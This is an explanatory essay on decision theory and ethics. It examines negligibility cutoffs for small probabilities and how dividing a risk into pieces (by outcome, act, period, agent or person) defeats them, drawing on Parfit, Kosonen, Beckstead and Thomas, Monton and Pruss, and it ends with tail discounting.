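# Can a risk be divided until it no longer counts? Negligibility cutoffs and the problem of how risks are counted

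## What is a negligibility cutoff, and how does dividing a risk get round it?

A negligibility cutoff is a probability below which a decision-maker gives a risk no weight. Risk managers usually call it a de minimis threshold, after the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and some philosophers have built cutoffs into their theories of rational choice and of morality. Cutoffs are problematic because the size of a risk depends on how it is divided. A large risk can be divided into many small ones that each fall below the cutoff, and someone who ignores each of these ignores the large risk too.

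In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined nuclear engineers who ignore every chance at or below one in a million. Each component in their reactors has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Parfit left the number of components and reactors open, but suppose there are 100 reactors with 1,000 components each, and that failures are statistically independent. The engineers then run the one-in-a-million chance 100,000 times a day, or a million times in ten days. The probability of no catastrophe in those ten days is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one is about 63%. After thirty days it is about 95%. The engineers ignore the risk throughout because they consider each component's daily chance separately, and each is small enough to ignore under their rule.

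Parfit concluded that people should not ignore any chance, however small, if the stakes are very high or if they will face it very many times. Defenders of cutoffs mostly reject the claim about stakes, since they want a cutoff largely so that they can ignore tiny chances of enormous outcomes. The claim about repetition is much harder for them to reject, because a 63% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny.

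Real safety engineers, unlike Parfit's, act on very small changes in risk. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, puts the rate of building collapses at perhaps one per million structure-years or lower, and credits the low rate to sustained effort in design, manufacture, maintenance and operation. Any single inspection changes the chance of disaster only very slightly. If inspectors ignored changes of that size, none of them would have a safety reason to inspect.

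### Why anyone wants a cutoff

Ordinary life seems to need a negligibility cutoff. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook who finds an ingredient missing and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook thinks about the time, the effort and whether the shops are open, but doesn't seriously consider the chance of killing someone on the way. A person who weighed every such possibility would never reach a decision. On this account, a cutoff is a way of coping with limited time and attention. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that regulators' cutoffs, such as the 1-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk, have no other justification, and that fully rational policymakers would not use them.

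The more ambitious reason comes from decision theory, and it needs some vocabulary. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An outcome is a way things may end up, given the choice. A state is a way the world might turn out that the chooser does not control: whether a wall contains asbestos is a state, and breathing in the dust after drilling is an outcome. To find the expected value of a prospect, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

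EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Because every possible outcome enters this sum, a sufficiently extreme one can dominate it, even if it is very unlikely. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days by magic in return for a little money, and you think he is almost certainly lying. But if you give his story some fixed, nonzero chance of being true, paying him has the higher expected value once he promises enough.

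Most people think you should keep the money. A cutoff implies this because it excludes the possibility that the stranger's story is true before you calculate the expected value. Decision rules that use such a cutoff are called probability discounting. The simplest one ignores every outcome with a probability below the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, and calculates the expected value from those.

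Cutoffs also help moral views on which some wrongs outrank any amount of lesser good. Suppose that no number of relieved headaches could justify killing an innocent person. Smith points out that the obvious way to put this into an expected-value calculation is to make the death infinitely bad, and an infinite badness stays infinite when multiplied by one in a billion. Driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers would then be forbidden, because the drive carries a tiny chance of killing someone. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, says that one attraction of ignoring improbable outcomes is that absolutist moral theories can then give guidance under risk.

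It matters which of these reasons we have for using a cutoff. If it is only meant to save effort, someone who ignores a divided risk has used it carelessly, and the remedy is to add up the pieces whenever there is reason to suspect that the total matters. The mugging and the absolute prohibition require a cutoff that holds even for a chooser who has unlimited time and can see both the pieces and the total. We then have to specify whether the chooser should compare each piece or the total with the cutoff.

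### Where the line has been put

Nearly three centuries ago, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that cases of very small probability should count for nothing. He was responding to the St. Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars for n flips. The expected prize is infinite, but almost nobody would pay much to play.

The French naturalist Buffon proposed a negligibility cutoff in 1777, in an essay that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Buffon reasoned that healthy men of that age don't fear dying that day, and that no fear is stronger than the fear of death, so any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli liked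 the method but thought 1 in 100,000 was a better figure, because the tables include the sick, who do fear death.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, records two later figures. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends discounting very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row, though he regards the choice as subjective, within reason.

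Buffon himself came close to the problem of division. He described a man who buys one ticket every day in a lottery with a single prize and ten thousand blanks, and offered him an even bet that he would die before he won. The chances of dying and of winning both grow with time. Yet Buffon took his cutoff for a negligible risk from the chance that a 56-year-old dies within a single day, 1 in 10,190. Even if that daily chance never rose with age, it would come to about 3.5% over a year and about 30% over ten years, which hardly anyone of 56 would call negligible.

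Lowering the cutoff, as Monton does, makes division harder but doesn't rule it out. A 1 in 100 risk must be split into a little over 100 equal pieces for each to fall below Buffon's cutoff, and into about 20 trillion for Monton's. Nobody will perform 20 trillion separate acts, but someone who only has to describe outcomes more finely can divide the risk into as many pieces as they like.

### How small chances add up

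The total risk from the pieces depends on how they are related. Here, p is the probability of each piece and n is the number of pieces.

If the n pieces are mutually exclusive, meaning at most one can happen, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, np. If they are independent, each fails to happen with probability 1 − p, all of them fail to happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is almost the same as np while np is small, but it falls further below np as np grows, because the same run of trials can contain more than one disaster.

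The pieces may also all depend on a single fact. Suppose the reactor components can fail only if one design calculation is wrong, the chance of that error is one in a million, and the error would make every component fail on the first day. The chance of a failure is then one in a million whether one reactor runs for one day or 100 reactors run for ten days. If the pieces are less closely connected, the total risk is somewhat higher. In general, it lies between the largest single piece and the sum of all the pieces.

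| How the pieces relate | Chance of at least one | 200 pieces of 1 in 20,000 | A million pieces of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | np | 1% | 100% |
| Independent | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 0.995% | 63.2% |
| All depend on one shared fact | p | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

The bottom row gives someone accused of splitting a real defence. When one shared fact governs all the pieces, their combined risk is no bigger than the risk of one piece, so someone who ignores each piece has ignored no more than that. An accuser who adds the pieces up exaggerates the chance of disaster, here by a factor of 200 or of a million.

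Dividing a risk among different people adds a complication. If each of 200 people has a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 in every row of the table, but the rows differ in how the deaths cluster. If one shared fact determines whether they die, the chance that anybody dies is only 1 in 20,000, but if anybody dies, all 200 do.

### One risk, cut five ways

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and a store holds 20,000 identical sealed canisters. One contains a lethal gas, but nobody knows which. Someone picks 200 canisters at random. Opening them all in a closed room with a man inside has a 200 in 20,000 chance, or 1 in 100, of killing him, which is a hundred times the cutoff. Each canister contributes a risk of 1 in 20,000, and these risks add up exactly because they are mutually exclusive: only one canister can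 be lethal.

The man can divide the risk by outcome. A lever opens all 200 canisters at once, and he gets a penny for pulling it. The value of his death is −V. If "he dies" is one outcome, it has a probability of 1 in 100 and contributes −V/100 to the expected value of pulling, which easily outweighs a penny. If "gas from canister 1 kills him", "gas from canister 2 kills him" and so on are 200 separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. That is under the cutoff, so they are all ignored under the simple rule. The only outcome left is survival with a penny, so under this rule he should pull the lever. Ordinary expected value is the same either way, because 200 × V/20,000 is V/100.

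Smith also gives a household example. One house in 10,000 in a district has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have the blue kind and half the brown, and the two are equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, a householder about to drill must consider "asbestos dust" (1 in 10,000) but may ignore "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust" (1 in 20,000 each).

He can also divide the risk by act, opening the canisters one at a time. Each opening is then a separate choice, and the first has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing him. If he survives the first 199, the chance on the last is 1 in 19,801, still well under the cutoff. Under the rule, he should also continue past the end of the crate and through the store, as long as he gets a penny each time, until only 10,000 canisters remain and the chance on the next one reaches 1 in 10,000. By then he will have taken an even chance of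 being killed in exchange for a hundred dollars.

Dividing the risk by period requires no further action from him. A timer opens one canister a day for 200 days while he lives in the room, and his chance of dying on any particular day is 1 in 20,000. Parfit's engineers got such small numbers by dividing the risk by both component and day.

A risk can also be divided among agents. Suppose 200 strangers each open one canister outside the man's door and let the air in. He still faces the full 1 in 100 risk, but no stranger has done anything with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of hurting him. Kosonen's Asteroid case applies the same structure to a rescue. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, and enough of them together would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system will succeed, the asteroid hits the Earth.

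Finally, a risk can be divided among the people exposed to it. If the 200 canisters are in 200 rooms with one person in each, and a single lever opens them all, nobody's own risk is above 1 in 20,000, but the chance that the lever kills someone is still 1 in 100. In Kosonen's Celebratory Gunfire, a man fires into the air over a crowded party. Each guest enjoys the moment and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody.

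### Redescribing one act and performing many

These divisions are not all of the same kind. When the man pulls the lever and lists his death under 200 headings, he divides only his description of the risk, and the same gas would still reach the same lungs. A natural reply is that his list was a bad one, and that a theory with a cutoff needs a rule of individuation, which determines when two outcomes count as one. Another option is to stop assessing outcomes one by one and ignore only a small, fixed amount of probability at the best and worst ends of their ranking.

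Opening the canisters one at a time is different, because there are 200 separate acts and he can stop after any of them. However the fortieth opening is described, it carries a risk of only about 1 in 20,000. Whatever is wrong with his conduct lies in the series. For a theory with a cutoff to count that conduct as wrong, it has to apply the cutoff to something longer than an act, such as the whole series or a lifetime. A rule that only tells him how to count outcomes doesn't help.

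When a risk is divided into periods, the periods may or may not correspond to separate choices. A man who signs a lease for 200 days makes one choice, and dividing his exposure into days only redescribes it. If he instead decides each morning whether to go back into the room, he makes 200 choices but runs the same risk of death. A rule applied to each choice separately, with death counted as a single outcome, forbids him to sign the lease but allows him to go back every morning.

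## Is there a correct way to count outcomes, and what goes wrong without one?

The man with the lever could ignore the risk of his own death because he divided it into 200 outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The obvious remedy is a rule that fixes how many outcomes he may use. Ordinary expected value needs no such rule, because it gives the same answer however many he uses. A short proof shows why the two methods differ.

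### Why no cutoff survives division

A decision rule gives a weight w(p) to a probability p of the man's death. Under expected value, w(p) = p, while under a rule with a negligibility cutoff t, w(p) = 0 whenever p is below t.

Now add a condition that stops him from changing his decision by rewriting his list. If a risk consists of two mutually exclusive pieces with probabilities p and q, its weight should equal the weights of the pieces added together:

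w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q)

Any rule that satisfies both conditions must ignore every risk. A risk of any probability P can be divided into n mutually exclusive pieces of probability P/n each, where n is a whole number larger than P/t. Each piece is below t and so has zero weight. By the addition condition, the whole risk has weight n × 0, which is zero. This holds even when P is 1, so certain death would also have zero weight.

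He can do this without canisters. While he pulls the lever, he can spin a wheel that has n equal sectors and affects nothing else. "He dies and the wheel stops on sector 1", "he dies and the wheel stops on sector 2" and so on are mutually exclusive outcomes, and he can make n as large as he likes.

Suppose we keep the addition condition but drop the cutoff, assuming only that a larger probability never weighs less than a smaller one. If certainty has weight c, dividing it into n equal probabilities gives each a weight of c/n, so a probability of m/n has weight mc/n. Any other probability p lies between fractions arbitrarily close to it, so its weight must be cp. Weight is therefore proportional to probability, which makes the rule expected value, with c setting the scale.

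Even with a smooth cutoff, a risk's weight can depend on how it is divided. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a discount function, which its author credits to Monton, that falls smoothly to zero at the threshold. For example, suppose the weight of any probability above 1 in 10,000 is that probability minus 1 in 10,000, and all other probabilities have zero weight. A risk of 1 in 100 then has a weight of 0.0099 when counted as a single item. If it is divided into 50 risks of 1 in 5,000, their total weight is 0.005, about half as much. If it is divided into 100 risks of 1 in 10,000, their total weight is zero.

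So a defender of cutoffs has to reject the addition condition or deny that weight depends on probability alone. Rejecting the addition condition requires picking one correct way to divide the possibilities, because otherwise whether a risk counts would depend on how the possibilities are described. If weight depends on more than probability, it can also depend on how an outcome ranks among the others, as in tail discounting.

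### The price of counting every chance in full

Weighting outcomes in proportion to their probability settles the counting problem but brings back Pascal's mugging. A one in a quadrillion chance of saving a quintillion lives counts as much as saving a thousand lives for sure. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this without creating another problem.

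In their story, God gives you a ticket on your deathbed for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap he offers multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

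Beckstead and Thomas generalise this into a choice between three kinds of theory. A reckless theory implies that you should give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory implies that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Every theory must be at least one of these. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a small enough drop in probability. A chain of such trades, each an improvement, leads from the sure thing to a gamble with as small a chance of winning as you like. If "better than" is transitive, that gamble is better than the sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

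The same argument works for harms. Someone who is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small probability of sufficiently many more years of it.

Theories with a cutoff are timid, but they can still lead a chooser to accept almost certain death. Suppose she values years of life in proportion to their number and uses Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Each of the first 9,205 swaps raises her expected number of years almost tenfold, so she accepts them all. Her ticket now has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so she will almost certainly die that night, just as she would without any cutoff. The next swap would take the probability below the cutoff, so she refuses it however many years the devil adds. With Monton's far lower cutoff, she would continue to about swap 35,200. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this kind of refusal and calls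 it "more of a feature than a bug", because anyone who thinks sufficiently improbable payoffs are worthless should refuse them.

That reply is harder to accept when a chance falls below the cutoff only because it is split into two parts. Beckstead and Thomas describe a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives if a golden ticket comes up in a raffle, and a better one that, if the same ticket comes up, has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The better mechanism nearly always saves ten times as many people, and at worst one fewer. If the ticket has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up and the cutoff is set at that level, the original mechanism counts. But the better one has a 0.0099% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.0001% chance of saving 999, both below the cutoff, so under the simple rule it has no value.

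One way to resist the mugger and keep proportional weights is to hold that value has an upper limit. The devil then runs out of better payoffs to offer, and dividing a risk still changes nothing. Beckstead and Thomas classify this view as timid too, and they doubt it, especially for harms, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. The unbounded alternative is also uncomfortable. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that anyone who always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough payoff should, in practice, spend all their effort pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be entirely sure that infinite value is unattainable.

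### How finely should we describe an outcome?

Anyone who finds the implications of proportional weights unacceptable needs a privileged way of dividing the possibilities into outcomes. Kosonen calls the difficulty of finding one the Outcome Individuation Problem. If outcomes are described in enough detail, each has a negligible probability. The forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives her example of human extinction. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 has a probability below almost any cutoff, while extinction from a pandemic at some time this century does not.

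Suppose extinction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century, equally likely in every year, and the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. Extinction this century counts. Extinction in a given decade has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which exactly meets the cutoff, so it counts too. Extinction in a given year has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and doesn't count. One person could therefore ignore the risk and another spend money on it, both applying the rule correctly, only because one thinks in years and the other in decades. Kosonen concludes that simple discounting gives no clear verdict about such risks.

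A defender of cutoffs can't always solve the problem by choosing a sensible description of the outcomes, because in some cases every natural description makes all of them improbable. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which a whole number K is drawn at random from −1 to some large N, and the player receives K dollars. If N is 19,998, there are 20,000 equally likely outcomes. The player loses a dollar at worst and wins about $10,000 on average, so she should obviously play. But with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, she must ignore every outcome and has nothing left to calculate with.

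Perhaps she should ignore improbable outcomes only until the probability ignored adds up to the cutoff, which here allows her to ignore two of the 20,000. Pruss objects that this doesn't settle which two. Suppose the top prize is a billion dollars instead of $19,998. The game is then worth about $60,000 on average if she ignores the two worst outcomes, but about $10,000 if she ignores the two best. Pruss's own solution is to ignore outcomes at both ends of the ranking, which is similar to tail discounting.

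Lowering the cutoff until something counts would deal with Pruss's game, but not with prospects in which every outcome has probability zero. Kosonen imagines a perfectly pointed dart thrown at a board on which every point gives a different prize. The probability of hitting any particular point is zero, so any cutoff above zero excludes every outcome. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same issue about an ordinary promise. If the devil offers you ten years of happy life with a probability of one half, you could count that as a single payoff or as a vast number of slightly different decades, each very improbable. You should accept if it is a single payoff, but if it is many, the cutoff implies that you should be indifferent, which is plainly wrong.

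### The opposite mistake

Grouping outcomes before applying the cutoff doesn't avoid these problems, since grouping has no natural stopping point either. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* notes that if we combine all outcomes first, we never ignore anything, because the probability that some outcome will happen is always 1. We would then be back to using expected value.

The essay's author tries to stop somewhere in between. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and you can trade one unit of value for sure for either of these prospects:

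| | Probability 1 in 1.5 million | Probability 1 in 1.5 million | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 10 million units | 1 unit | 0 |
| Prospect B | 10 million units | 9 million units | 0 |

Each nonzero payoff, taken alone, has a probability below the cutoff. If you combine the two payoffs in each row and average them, A offers about 5 million units and B offers 9.5 million, each with a probability of about 1.3 in a million. Both now count, and both are worth far more than the unit you hold. For B this seems right, because two similar large prizes together have a probability above the cutoff. For A it is a mistake by the theory's own standard, because the 10 million units were too improbable to count until you averaged them with a trivial prize of one unit.

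The proposed fix is to combine payoffs only if they are close enough in size, say within a factor of ten of each other. A is then worth nothing, and B still counts. This tolerance is a second number to choose, alongside the cutoff, and it doesn't fully solve the problem. If a prospect has two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times larger than the one before, none are close enough to combine and each has a probability below the cutoff. The essay admits that it has no solution to this case, though it doubts that any decision theory handles it well.

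### Counting outcomes by preference

Kosonen considers a more principled rule, which she calls Individuation by Preference. Two outcomes are different if and only if the chooser prefers one to the other. If the chooser is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, those count as one outcome, and the chooser adds their probabilities before comparing the sum with the cutoff.

This rule gives sensible answers in the examples that made the problem look silly. In Smith's example, blue and brown asbestos are equally harmful, so the householder has no reason to prefer one to the other. "Asbestos dust" is therefore one outcome, and it is probable enough to count. The man with the lever doesn't care which canister kills him, so his 200 headings become one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100, and he leaves the lever alone. In Pascal's mugging, the rule combines every outcome as good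 as a thousand quadrillion happy days. Their total probability may still be tiny, in which case Pascal can keep his money.

But people usually do have preferences about when bad things happen. The man deciding whether to sign the 200-day lease on the room with the timer would rather die on day 13 than on day 12, since he gets another day of life. Under the preference rule, his deaths on different days are therefore 200 different outcomes. Each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores all of them and signs. Extinction has the same problem. Most people would prefer it to come a year later, so the rule that was supposed to settle whether to count by years or decades leads us to count by years, or days, or seconds.

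Differences of this kind are also easy to create. Someone who wants the man to pull the original lever can promise to pay his heirs one cent if canister 1 kills him, two cents if canister 2 does, and so on. If he cares about his heirs at all, he now prefers some of the deaths to others, and his 1 in 100 risk is divided into risks too small to count, at a cost of about a dollar.

Kosonen contrasts her rule with the philosopher John Broome's Principle of Individuation by Justifiers, under which outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If a superstitious man would rather die from an even-numbered canister, his preference doesn't divide the risk unless it is rational. Broome's principle doesn't help with the timer, though, because it is rational to want an extra day of life, or an extra cent for your heirs. The principle also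 requires us to know which preferences are rational before we have a theory of rational choice to apply.

Kosonen grants that some people might accept counting by preference if its only remaining problem were cases like the dartboard, where every outcome has zero probability, since such cases are rare in practice. I think the timer is a more serious problem, because most real hazards can strike at many different times, and people care when they do.

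### When a better option comes out worse

Kosonen argues that even if we had a satisfactory way of counting outcomes, cutoffs would still conflict with a principle called statewise dominance. The principle says that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some possible state. Jeffrey Russell, whom Kosonen quotes, says that if dominance reasoning is wrong, "then I don't want to be right". We compare prospects in order to get better outcomes, and the dominant option can't turn out worse.

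Kosonen gives the name Naive Discounting to the simple rule that ignores improbable outcomes and scales up the rest. Her first case needs only two states, and the probability of state 1 is below the cutoff:

| | State 1 (below the cutoff) | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $0 |

A is a free lottery ticket and B is nothing. Once the chooser ignores the chance of winning the million dollars, the two rows are identical, so she is indifferent between them. The violation occurs because the rule deletes the only state in which the options differ. The research organisation Rethink Priorities similarly argues in *an epistemic defense of rounding down* that if we ignore every event below the threshold, we can't choose rationally among options that differ only in those events. Barrington adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk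 and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one that is equally improbable.

Lexical Discounting is a natural repair. The chooser first compares options while ignoring improbable outcomes, and if they tie, she compares their full expected values. The free lottery ticket now wins. But Kosonen has another case, with a cutoff of 0.03 (unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple) and dollars standing in for value:

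| | State 1 (0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in state 2, so B dominates A. Under the cutoff, the chooser ignores A's 0.01 chance of $100. The remaining probability is 0.99, of which 0.5 leads to $10, so A is worth 0.5/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05. She also ignores B's 0.02 chance of $100, so B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or exactly $5. She therefore strictly prefers A, even though B dominates it.

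Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 moved that state from a group probable enough to count into one too improbable to count. When the chooser ignores the state, she divides its probability between the remaining outcomes, and half of it goes to getting nothing, so the improvement costs her five cents.

### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

The problem in the last case came from deleting different states for A and for B. State Discounting deletes states directly and keeps the tiebreaker. In the table above, states 2 and 3 each have a probability below 0.03, so the chooser ignores them for both options. A and B then tie, and the chooser picks B because it has the higher full expected value.

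However, states need individuating just as outcomes do, which Kosonen calls the State Individuation Problem. For example, "a heads-up coin on a Tuesday" is less probable than "a heads-up coin". She suggests treating two states as one when the difference between them doesn't affect the value of the options. We then have to decide which options to consider, and she distinguishes three answers.

Pairwise State Discounting consults two options at a time. Suppose the cutoff is 0.02, and a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100:

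| | Number 1 (0.01) | Number 2 (0.01) | Numbers 3 to 100 (0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

A and B each pay the same on number 1 as on number 2, so when the chooser compares them, the two numbers form one state with a probability of 0.02, which is just high enough to count. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so she prefers A. When she compares B with C, number 1 is a state by itself, with a probability of 0.01, so she ignores it. B is then worth $10 and C is worth $1, so she prefers B. When she compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently on them, so she ignores both. In the one remaining state, C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so she prefers C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

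The cycle arises because A's 2% chance of $1,000 counts as one state when A is compared with B, but as two when A is compared with C. Someone with these preferences has no best option among the three, and she may also be easy to exploit. If she holds C, she will pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back.

Set-Dependent State Discounting defines states using all the available options at once. When A, B and C are available, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so the chooser ignores both and picks B, which pays $10 in the remaining states. There is no cycle within the set. But if C is withdrawn, numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state, and she switches from B to A, even though she would never have chosen C.

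This makes splitting very easy. If the man with the lever can only pull it or leave it, the 200 ways of dying form one state with a probability of 1 in 100, and he leaves it. Now a bookmaker offers him a third option, which is to leave the lever alone and pay a penny for a bet that wins k dollars if canister k is the lethal one, for any k from 1 to 200. The bet pays a different amount for each canister, so the lethal state splits into 200 states with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each, and he ignores them all. In the one remaining state the lever earns him a penny and the bet loses one, so he now pulls the lever, although all that has changed is that he was offered a bet he doesn't take.

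Both versions also violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Kosonen shows this with two coins that can land on their edge. The cutoff is again 0.03. Coin A pays $10 for heads (probability 0.5), nothing for tails (0.49) and $100 for the edge (0.01). Coin B pays the same prizes with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Both coins give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, but B gives twice the chance of $100, so B is better by stochastic dominance.

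Every state in which either coin lands on its edge falls below the cutoff. Four states remain, with these probabilities after scaling up:

| | Both heads (0.253) | A heads, B tails (0.253) | A tails, B heads (0.247) | Both tails (0.247) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |

A comes out at about $5.05 and B at $5, so A ranks higher. The prizes and their probabilities are the same as in the earlier table, where State Discounting correctly favoured B. The only change is that two separate coins now determine the payoffs, instead of one set of four states. Ignoring the edges lowers B's value more, because more of B's advantage lies there.

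Kosonen's remaining version, Baseline State Discounting, compares each option separately with a status quo in which nothing happens. Other options on the menu can no longer affect how states divide, so the cycle disappears, but the rule again violates statewise dominance. Suppose the machine again picks a number from 1 to 100, and the cutoff is 0.03. A pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. B pays $10 on 1 to 49 and $100 on 50 and 51. Both pay nothing on higher numbers. B is better on number 50 and the same everywhere else. Compared with the status quo, the state in which A pays $100 has a probability of 0.01 and the state in which B pays $100 has a probability of 0.02, so the chooser ignores both. Number 50 therefore counts for A, as part of the large state that pays $10, but not for B. The values are again $5.05 for A and $5 for B, so the rule ranks the worse option higher.

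### Can we just add dominance?

Monton handles the simplest of these cases by adding dominance reasoning to the cutoff. A chooser would first discard any dominated option and then apply the cutoff to the rest. She would accept the free lottery ticket and prefer B to A in every case above where B dominates. Monton also argues that dominance violations shouldn't count against cutoffs in particular, since expected utility theory has them too. If a dart has zero probability of hitting a given point, a prize for hitting it adds nothing to the expected value, even though the dart could hit it. That is a fair point about zero probabilities, but cutoffs also produce violations at probabilities such as 1 in 20,000, which come up all the time.

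Kosonen finds the two-stage procedure ad hoc, though she grants that some people may give up some simplicity for a better fit with intuition. Her objection has force because the added rule doesn't explain why the cutoff misjudged the options, and it stops helping as soon as dominance is slightly incomplete. Beckstead and Thomas make the second point about prospects that almost dominate others. In Pruss's game, for example, playing doesn't dominate staying out, because there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a dollar. The dominance rule therefore doesn't apply, and the player still has to ignore all 20,000 outcomes, including the 19,998 in which she wins money.

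Adding dominance can also create new inconsistencies. In the earlier Lexical Discounting case, A is worth $5.05 and B is worth $5 after discounting, although B dominates A. A chooser offered only A and a sure $5.02 takes A. If B is also available, she discards A because B dominates it, then takes the sure $5.02 because she prefers it to B. Her choice between A and the sure payment therefore depends on an option she doesn't choose, which was also a problem for Set-Dependent State Discounting.

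Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts about tiny chances as extreme as the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Cibinel also holds that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't avoid this dilemma. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss.

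## Does ignoring only the extreme outcomes solve the problem?

Naive, Lexical and State Discounting all compare single outcomes or single states with the cutoff, so each needs a way to tell where one stops and the next begins. Tail Discounting doesn't. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, however many outcomes lie there. Kosonen, who takes the view from Beckstead and Thomas, considers it more plausible than the simpler rules. With a cutoff of t, it works like this:

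1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove probability from the bottom of the ranking until the amount removed equals t. If the worst outcome has a probability below t, remove all of it and take the rest from the next worst. Do the same from the top.
3. Divide each remaining probability by 1 − 2t, so that they sum to 1 again, and calculate the expected value.
4. If two prospects tie, compare their full expected values, with nothing removed.

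Suppose the man with the lever again lists his death under 200 headings, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and uses a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. These headings are all at the bottom of his ranking. Removing 1 in 10,000 of probability from the bottom removes two of them, and the other 198 still add up to 0.99%. If he had listed his death as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100, the same removal would also have left 0.99%, so he doesn't pull the lever in either case.

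The tricks that defeated counting by preference fail here too. If his heirs are promised a different number of cents for each canister, he removes the two deaths that pay them least, and 198 remain. If he is considering the 200-day lease on the room with the timer, he removes death on days 1 and 2, the worst outcomes, and still faces the risk of death on the other 198 days.

### Why finer descriptions make no difference

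Let Q(u) be the value a chooser reaches after climbing a fraction u of the way up the ranking, so that Q(0.5) is the median. Tail Discounting values a prospect at the average of Q(u) between t and 1 − t:

value = 1/(1 − 2t) × ∫ Q(u) du, taken from u = t to u = 1 − t

Statisticians call this a trimmed mean. Dividing an outcome into equally good parts doesn't change Q(u) at any point, so it doesn't change the value. Dividing it into parts that differ by a cent changes Q(u) by at most a cent.

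Under Tail Discounting, a risk can't be divided until it no longer counts, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. A 1 in 20,000 chance can have no weight at the bottom of the ranking of outcomes but full weight in the middle.

The rule also handles Pruss's game, in which a player faces 20,000 equally likely prizes. The cutoff removes the two worst outcomes and the two best. The other 19,996 average $9,998.50, so she plays. Replacing the top prize with a billion dollars doesn't change this average, because the cutoff removes the top prize. A dartboard on which every point has zero probability of being hit causes no difficulty either, since the chooser removes a region at each end of the ranking rather than checking each point.

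Kosonen's 0.03 case, which made several other rules prefer a worse option, also comes out right:

| | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
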